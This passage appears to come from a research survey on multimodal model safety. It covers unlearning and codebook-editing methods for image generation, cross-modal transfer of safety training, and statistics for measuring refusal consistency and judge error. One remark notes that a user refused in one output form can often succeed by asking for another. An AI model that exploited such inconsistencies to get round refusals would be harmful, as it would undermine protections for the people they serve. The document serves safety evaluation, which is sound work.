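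Models that draw token by token need a different method. Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, used the model's own predictions to train it away from a subject. A frozen copy first draws the forbidden subject. At each position in the picture, the software calculates the copy's scores for the next image token with the prompt and without it, then sets a target for the model in training:

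target = score without prompt − η · (score with prompt − score without prompt)

The part in brackets is what the prompt adds, and η sets how strongly training pushes in the opposite direction. Both scores have to start from the same half-finished picture. When the researchers used two different ones, the model Liquid lost its ability to draw properly long before the Coca-Cola brand disappeared from its pictures. Training on every position at once removed the brand within 20 steps, while training on single positions had no effect in the first 40.

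On adversarial prompts, Liquid's nudity score fell from 91.58 to 3.15. Shakibania and colleagues report that the model stayed useful overall.

Training a model only on pictures can still change the parameters it uses for text. *EAR* (2025) removes subjects from Janus-Pro's drawings mainly by retraining attention weights in its language model, which also writes its text answers. Such training can damage the model's text, as training on anime pictures did in the experiment by Colasurdo and colleagues.

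### Editing the table of image tokens

A method from June 2026 changes a much smaller part of the model. Every image token has a row of numbers in the codebook, and the model feeds that row back into itself before predicting the next token. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) describes how to edit this table:

1. The model draws pictures for prompts that share one kind of harm, and then judges which of its own pictures are harmful.
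2. It rewrites the prompts behind those pictures, replacing the unsafe terms and changing as little else as possible, and draws the safe versions.
3. For each pair of pictures, the software subtracts the safe picture's rows from the harmful picture's. Averaging over many pairs should cancel most differences in background and leave the harmful part.
4. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the few directions that account for most of what is left.
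5. The software removes those directions from every row in the table.

If W is the table and the columns of V are the harmful directions, the new table is

W_new = W · (I − V · Vᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. With only two numbers per row and a harmful direction of (1, 0), the row (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The method therefore doesn't swap unsafe tokens for safe ones. It changes the whole table, which makes sense because a patch of bare skin can belong to a harmless portrait.

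The edit at first damaged harmless pictures, lowering a score for how well they match their prompts from 30.48 to 26.11. The researchers then fine-tuned the table on safe pictures, allowing changes only in directions perpendicular to the harmful ones, and the score recovered to 30.19. They repeated the process, adding 100 pairs each time, until it stopped helping after about three rounds.

In the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, the method reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 32% to 18% for violent prompts, from 47% to 28% for shocking ones and from 9% to 5% for sexual ones. More than half of the unsafe pictures remained in each group. The method also works better for some harms than others. On another set of prompts, it roughly halved pornographic results, from 37% to 19%, but reduced fraudulent ones only from 22% to 17%. Each token describes a small patch of the picture, and every patch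 of a forged document can look like a patch of a real one.

The model itself produced the labels, which matched human judgments on 78% to 91% of pictures, depending on the subject. With human labels, the fraud figure fell slightly further, to 14%.

The researchers also compared their method with one that edits the model's weights. In the table, FID measures picture quality (lower is better), GenEval measures how well pictures match their prompts, and MMMU measures text ability.

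| Version of Janus-Pro | Unsafe pictures, sexual prompts | FID | GenEval | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.8% | 68.8 | 0.64 | 29.1 |
| Edited weights | 7.5% | 92.1 | 0.54 | 26.7 |
| Edited token table | 4.4% | 70.7 | 0.62 | 29.0 |

The table is weaker evidence for separate training than it appears, because the method in the middle row is a poor baseline. The researchers adapted it from a technique for reducing hallucinations, so its performance is little evidence of how a backbone trained to refuse would behave. The original model's MMMU score was also low, so it had little text ability to lose.

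### Whether training in one form reaches another

If safety training on text carried over to image generation, a developer could skip most of the separate safety training for images. Results from guard models suggest that the ability to recognize harm carries over fairly well between media, but training that changes what a model produces seems to carry over much less.

Colasurdo and colleagues taught Janus-Pro Welsh from text, but its pictures from Welsh prompts hardly improved, closing only 3% of the gap to its pictures from English prompts. This was a hard test because the model had read encyclopedia articles and never practised following instructions in Welsh. Refusal training might carry over from text to pictures better because it uses instructions.

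Experiments on removing knowledge give a similar result, though they test how models interpret images, not how they generate them. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025), models that had learned facts from images kept most of their accuracy on images after the researchers used written descriptions to train them to forget those facts. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) found that forgetting trained on text and images together carried over to text-only tests better than forgetting trained on text alone carried over to tests with images. A developer who can use only one kind of safety data should therefore probably not choose text alone.

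### Arguments for shared and separate training

The best argument for shared training is that the developer can correct a mistake in one place. If the model wrongly treats a new slur as harmless, one set of examples could fix that in text, signs in images, and speech. A shared backbone can also take the conversation into account, whereas an edited token table would treat a bloodstained knife the same way whatever the user had said.

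A shared set of norms lets developers correct errors in one place, but an error in it can also affect every type of output. If a shared guard fails to detect a disguised request, it will miss it whichever component was going to answer. Because training on text transfers weakly to drawing, shared training still needs picture examples, which removes much of the saving.

Separate training suits harms that exist in only one medium. Training on written refusals won't teach a speech component to stay in its assigned voice, and a rule about how much of a wound to show has to be trained with images. If the training changes only the image-generating component, the model's text can't get worse. Because the protection is in the weights, it is also included when a developer releases them, whereas a guard model is separate.

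Training picture output separately does more damage with each correction. *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities* (2026) taught unified models to draw 19 new subjects, one after another, and tracked how well they still drew the first. One measure of image quality fell from 0.67 to 0.07 in Janus-Pro. In BAGEL, which has separate parameters for drawing, it fell from 0.86 to 0.49. Removing subjects may do less damage than adding them, but a developer who runs a new round of picture training for every new kind of harm should expect some decline.

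It makes sense to divide the training the same way as the rules, with shared training for slurs, threats and dangerous instructions and separate training for gore, faces and voices. This is a judgment, since no experiment has shown that combining the two methods works better than using either alone.

A fair comparison would start with three identical copies of a unified model that already refuses well in text. One copy would get safety training in the backbone, another only in the parts that generate images, and the third would divide the same training between the two. All three would need the same harmful subjects, number of examples and amount of computation. Researchers would then have to adjust the copies until all three refused or spoiled the same share of harmless requests, because otherwise the most cautious copy would look the safest. Leaving a few harmful subjects out of the image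 safety training would show how much refusal carries over from text to images.

Nobody appears to have compared training one set of norms for all outputs with training a separate set for each. Rao and Rachuri used nearly the right design, comparing joint and separate training on the same model and data, but they measured the quality of the answers and pictures, not their safety.

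## How to measure consistency and how far to trust the results

Comparing these training methods would require a measure of consistency. The simplest is the difference between a model's refusal rates for text and for images, but that difference can be zero even when the model refuses many requests in one format and fulfills them in the other.

### Equal refusal rates with different verdicts

Suppose a tester sends a model 100 matched requests for text and pictures and gets these invented results:

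| | Refused to draw | Drew the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused to write** | 65 | 15 |
| **Wrote the text** | 15 | 5 |

The model refuses 80% of the requests in each form, so comparing the averages shows no gap. But it refuses 30 of the 100 requests in only one form, and a user who gets a refusal in one form can often succeed by asking for the other.

The verdicts agree 70% of the time, which sounds fairly consistent. But two unrelated processes that each refused 80% of requests would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

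κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example it is 0.02 / 0.32, or about 0.06.

A kappa this low can occur even if the model has the same norms for text and pictures. If every request had an 80% chance of refusal on every attempt, in either form, the tester would expect 32 disagreements, about as many as in the table. The tester can check for this by sending the same requests twice and asking for text both times. If the two text runs also disagree on about 30 requests, the model's behavior varies randomly from run to run, but if they disagree on only two, the form of the output affects its refusals.

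A very safe model can also have a low kappa. Suppose that out of 100 requests, a model refuses 96 in both forms, two only in text and two only in pictures. Its decisions match 96% of the time, but the agreement expected by chance is slightly higher, so kappa is just below zero. Testers should therefore publish all four counts along with kappa.

McNemar's test, the standard paired test, checks whether the model refuses more often in one form than in the other. It uses only the requests with different verdicts. If the form made no difference to the refusal rate, each of these requests would be equally likely to be refused in either form. A split of 15 to 15 gives no sign of a difference in refusal rates, even though the verdicts differed on 30 requests.

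Pairing the results for each request can reveal a gap that separate averages leave in doubt. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, a model refuses 60 in both forms, 12 only in text, 2 only in pictures and 26 in neither. Its refusal rates are 72% in text and 62% in pictures. If the model were equally likely to refuse in either form, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time. A test that treated the two rates as coming from unrelated sets of requests would put the chance of a gap at least this large at about 13%, which most researchers would not count as evidence of a real difference.

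### A consistency score for inputs

The best-developed consistency score was designed for inputs. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, a benchmark first released in August 2025, turned 972 harmful requests into 24 versions each, using different mixtures of text, images, video and audio. For each version they calculated a safety score:

safety = (1 − U) · (1 + 0.5 · R) / 1.5

U is the unsafe rate and R the refusal rate, both counted only among requests that the model understood. The consistency score is then

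consistency = e^(−5σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the 24 safety scores. If all 24 are equal, σ is 0 and the consistency score is 1. These are the results for five of the 11 models:

| Model | Average safety | Safety on the worst version | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| VITA-1.5 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
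| Unified-IO 2 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Unified-IO 2 is the least safe of the 11 models and also the most consistent, because it fails about equally often whatever the input. The score is therefore useful only alongside a measure of safety. Because it is based on averages, it can also hide individual disagreements. A model with the 30 disagreements in the first example would get a perfect 1 as long as its unsafe rates for text and pictures were equal.

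A tester could adapt the score to outputs by keeping the typed request the same and varying only the form of the answer. The tester would have to drop the refusal term, because a model that always replied with something harmless but never refused would score only 0.67 for safety, and a model in forced image mode cannot refuse. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Peng and colleagues measured unsafe rates of 0.8% for writing and 19.5% for drawing. These rates give a consistency score of about 0.49 with the refusal term and 0.63 without it, but this is only an illustration because the requests weren't matched.

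With just two forms, σ is half the difference between them, so the formula adds no information beyond that difference. It would be more informative to report the share of requests that get the same verdict in every form, along with the highest unsafe rate of any form.

### Building matched requests

In UniSAFE, Lee and colleagues used each target picture in several tasks. One target shows a makeup artist on a film set finishing a fake bullet wound on an actor's leg. In the drawing task, the prompt describes this scene. In the editing task, the model receives a photograph of the leg and an instruction to add a ragged cavity and a glossy red liquid. In another task, the model builds up the wound over four turns. Two annotators checked that every version could plausibly lead to the target, and a third settled disagreements.

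All of these tasks end in a picture, so the shared targets isolate differences in the input. They don't help compare pictures with text, because the text requests have separate targets. In one text request, the user asks for a full draft of a fake bank security alert, supposedly for a training course.

To match requests across output forms, a tester should choose the content first and then vary only the form. The content could be a notice from a particular bank that tells customers to confirm their passwords at a given link. The tester then asks the model to write the notice, draw it as a poster or read it aloud. Two people should check that a successful answer would do the same harm in each form.

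Some subjects can't be converted from text tasks to picture tasks. Peng and colleagues left psychological manipulation, dishonest advice and biased opinions out of their picture tasks, partly because a single image can hardly convey them. They kept these subjects in the text tasks, so their averages for text and pictures cover different kinds of harm. A fair comparison would leave such subjects out of both averages and report them separately.

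Even simple conversions often fail. When Pan and colleagues generated images to stand in for harmful phrases, two AI models both classified the first attempt as a match in only 80.6% of cases. The most common fault was a missing object.

### Separating refusal from inability

Open models can look safer than commercial ones because they are less capable. When Lee and colleagues asked models to combine two pictures, the open models produced unsafe outputs 27.6% of the time on average, compared with 39.2% for the commercial ones. The open models' rate was probably lower because they often failed at the task.

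Pan and colleagues checked whether each model understood the input by asking it a harmless question about what it perceived, then dropped the requests it had misunderstood. For outputs, researchers also need to check whether the model can produce the content. Aerni and colleagues tested this by forcing Janus-Pro to draw feet after it had learned to refuse such requests.

A tester can check whether the model is able to produce a kind of content by asking for a harmless version of the request. For the fake bank notice, this could be a notice of the same length and layout about new opening hours. This is safer than forcing the model to draw forbidden content, which is rarely possible with a commercial product and creates the pictures the policy prohibits. The tester should keep only the requests whose harmless versions the model can produce as both text and image, so that the text and image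 results cover the same requests.

### Judging an output with and without the request

The judge model can introduce a gap of its own. Peng and colleagues call an output's safety given the user's aim contextual safety, and its safety judged alone intrinsic safety. They compared their judge with human annotators on both:

| Task | Agreement with humans, contextual | Agreement with humans, intrinsic | Kappa, contextual | Kappa, intrinsic |
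|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write text | 97.6% | 95.6% | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Draw a picture | 92.3% | 92.8% | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Edit a picture | 93.0% | 79.9% | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The judge model did worst on edited images when it wasn't given the request. Human annotators also found this task hard, with an average kappa of 0.63 between them, so a better judge model might not help much.

### How unequal errors distort a gap

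If a judge makes more mistakes on pictures than on text, it can create a gap where none exists or hide a real one. Let θ be the true unsafe rate, s the share of unsafe outputs that the judge catches and c the share of harmless outputs that it clears. The measured rate is

measured = θ · s + (1 − θ) · (1 − c)

Suppose a model's outputs are unsafe 20% of the time in both text and pictures (all figures here are invented). On text, the judge catches 95% of unsafe outputs and clears 98% of harmless ones, so the measured rate is 20.6%. On pictures, it catches 90% but clears only 80%, so the measured rate is 34%. The tester would report a gap of 13 points that doesn't exist. If the judge instead cleared 98% of harmless pictures but caught only 60% of unsafe ones, the measured rate would be 13.6%, and pictures would look safer than text. An overall agreement figure such as 79.9% doesn't show which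 of these errors the judge is making.

Judge errors also make matched verdicts look less consistent. The table gives intrinsic error rates of 4.4% for texts and 20.1% for edited pictures. If the judge erred independently at these rates, about 23 of every 100 pairs with the same true verdict would appear to differ, enough to account for most of the 30 disagreements in the first example.

If the tester knows the error rates, the formula can be turned around:

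θ = (measured + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

For the pictures measured at 34%, this gives 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating s and c from outputs that people have also labelled. In one of its examples, getting the uncertainty range below 10 percentage points takes about 200 labelled outputs, however many outputs the judge has rated.

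Each output form needs its own labels. Correcting the picture rate with the text error rates would give 34.4%, which leaves the false gap in place. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the same problem can arise when comparing two models. The denominator in the formula, s + c − 1, is called Youden's J and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology exam questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. In one such comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler compared models rather than output forms, but the arithmetic is the same.

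### How much the choice of judge matters

Peng and colleagues repeated part of their test with a judge about 30 times larger, from the same family. These are the contextual unsafe rates, without the few outputs that the larger judge's provider blocked:

| Output | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, text | 0.8% | 1.4% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, drawings | 19.1% | 43.2% | 74.9% |
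| BAGEL, text | 46.3% | 49.0% | 95.7% |
| BAGEL, drawings | 20.7% | 39.9% | 74.5% |

Peng and colleagues' conclusion that their results don't depend on a single judge holds for which form looks safer, but not for how much safer. With a different judge, Gemini's gap grows from 18 points to 42, while BAGEL's advantage in pictures shrinks from 26 points to 9.

The larger judge isn't necessarily the better one. The smaller judge agreed with human annotators on 92.3% of drawings, and the two judges agreed with each other on about 75%. If the drawings in the two checks were similar, the larger judge agreed with the annotators on at most about 83%. The larger judge was probably stricter than they were.

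Lee and colleagues also published separate results for each of UniSAFE's three judges. The table shows the unsafe rate for pictures drawn from a written prompt minus the rate for text written from one, in percentage points:

| Model tested | Judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judged by GPT-5 nano | Judged by Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +25.2 | +16.2 | +19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | +22.8 | −3.4 | +3.4 |
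| BAGEL | +12.5 | +10.1 | +14.4 |

The gaps for GPT-5 and BAGEL have the same direction whichever model judges them, but Gemini's gap depends almost entirely on the judge. It is largest when the judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also wrote the text. This may not be favoritism, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the most lenient of the three judges towards text from GPT-5 and BAGEL. Human raters scored a sample on a risk scale from 0 to 3. They found Gemini's text riskier than its drawings (an average of 1.69 compared with 1.42) and GPT-5's drawings riskier than its text (0.92 compared with 0.63).

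Lee and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between the judges' average scores and the human averages across 20 combinations of model and task. This suggests that the judges can tell which models are riskier overall. But the models differ so much that the correlation can be high even when the judges are wrong about whether a particular model's text or pictures are riskier.

### Why two benchmarks disagree about BAGEL

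BAGEL is less safe in pictures than in text according to one benchmark and safer in pictures according to the other. Peng and colleagues publish the share of safe outputs, 63.6% for pictures and 51.4% for text. Converted to unsafe rates, the figures are:

| Benchmark | Unsafe pictures | Unsafe text |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 66.8% | 54.5% |
| Peng and colleagues | 36.4% | 48.6% |

The two benchmarks' results conflict mostly on images, where they differ by 30 points, compared with 6 points for text. The closeness of the text results may be a coincidence, because one benchmark uses disguised text requests, while most of those in the other state the harm openly.

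Part of the difference comes from the categories. Peng and colleagues used 30 drawing prompts in each of 13 subcategories. Three of these concern private information, where BAGEL's pictures were mostly safe, and UniSAFE has no privacy category for pictures. Six of the 13 have a fairly clear counterpart in UniSAFE: hatred, sex, violence, illegal activities, self-harm and dangerous behavior. Exactly half of BAGEL's pictures in these six were unsafe. Restricting the comparison to similar subjects removes almost 14 of the 30 points of difference. Peng and colleagues don't break down BAGEL's written answers in the same way, so this comparison can't be repeated for text.

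The results also depend on the judge. With the larger judge, BAGEL's contextual unsafe rate nearly doubled for images but barely changed for text. Peng and colleagues don't report the combined contextual and intrinsic rate for the larger judge, which could be high enough to reverse the ranking of text and images by unsafe rate. In UniSAFE, BAGEL's unsafe rate for images ranged from 55.4% to 79.8% depending on the judge.

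The prompts probably account for much of the rest. The UniSAFE prompt for the bullet wound has 42 words and mentions exposed muscle tissue and dripping blood, so a model that follows it closely will draw gore. The drawing prompts that Peng and colleagues took from an existing dataset are much shorter, averaging about 18 tokens, and leave more to the model. The bullet wound is also a debatable case because the prompt makes clear that it is film makeup. Lee and colleagues told their judges to go by what the picture shows, regardless of intent.

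Neither result is wrong, but neither shows how BAGEL's pictures compare with its text in general. Having each team's judges score the other team's pictures would help to separate the causes, and would require no new pictures if both teams kept their outputs. If UniSAFE's judges also rated about 36% of the other benchmark's pictures unsafe, the prompts and categories would explain the difference. If they rated closer to 67% unsafe, the difference would come from the scoring.

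### A minimal protocol

A test of output consistency could be fairly small and still avoid most of these problems:

1. Choose about 300 harmful subjects that make sense in every form being tested. For each, write one request and change only the form it asks for.
2. Give every harmful request a harmless twin of similar difficulty. The twins show whether the model can produce such content at all, and how often it refuses when it shouldn't. The permitted uses listed in UniSAFE's rules, such as a clearly labelled example of a document's security features, are a good source.
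3. Record which model produced each output, which filters were running and whether the software allowed the model to decline. Otherwise a gap between two products could pass for a gap within one model.
4. Send every request five times in each form, so that random variation doesn't look like a difference in norms.
5. Have people label about 200 outputs in each form, including both safe and unsafe ones, and use them to correct the judge's rates for that form. For speech, the people labelling should hear the recording.
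6. Report the unsafe rate and over-refusal for each form, the four counts of matched verdicts, kappa within and between forms, and a paired test. Give the results by subject too, because an average can hide a model that is strict about nudity and lax about forged documents.

A report should give the results for the harmless twins alongside the unsafe rates. Suppose a model is unsafe 2% of the time in both text and pictures, but refuses 3% of harmless text requests and 25% of harmless picture requests (invented figures). The unsafe rates are the same, but users with harmless requests are refused far more often when they want pictures than when they want text.

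For text and pictures, this comes to 6,000 outputs and 400 human labels. If the verdicts differ on 30% of the requests, a single run of 300 pairs can measure the gap in refusal rates to within about 6 percentage points, compared with about 11 points for 100 pairs. The five attempts reduce random variation further but don't count as five times as many requests, so the tester should treat all attempts at one subject as a single unit when calculating uncertainty.
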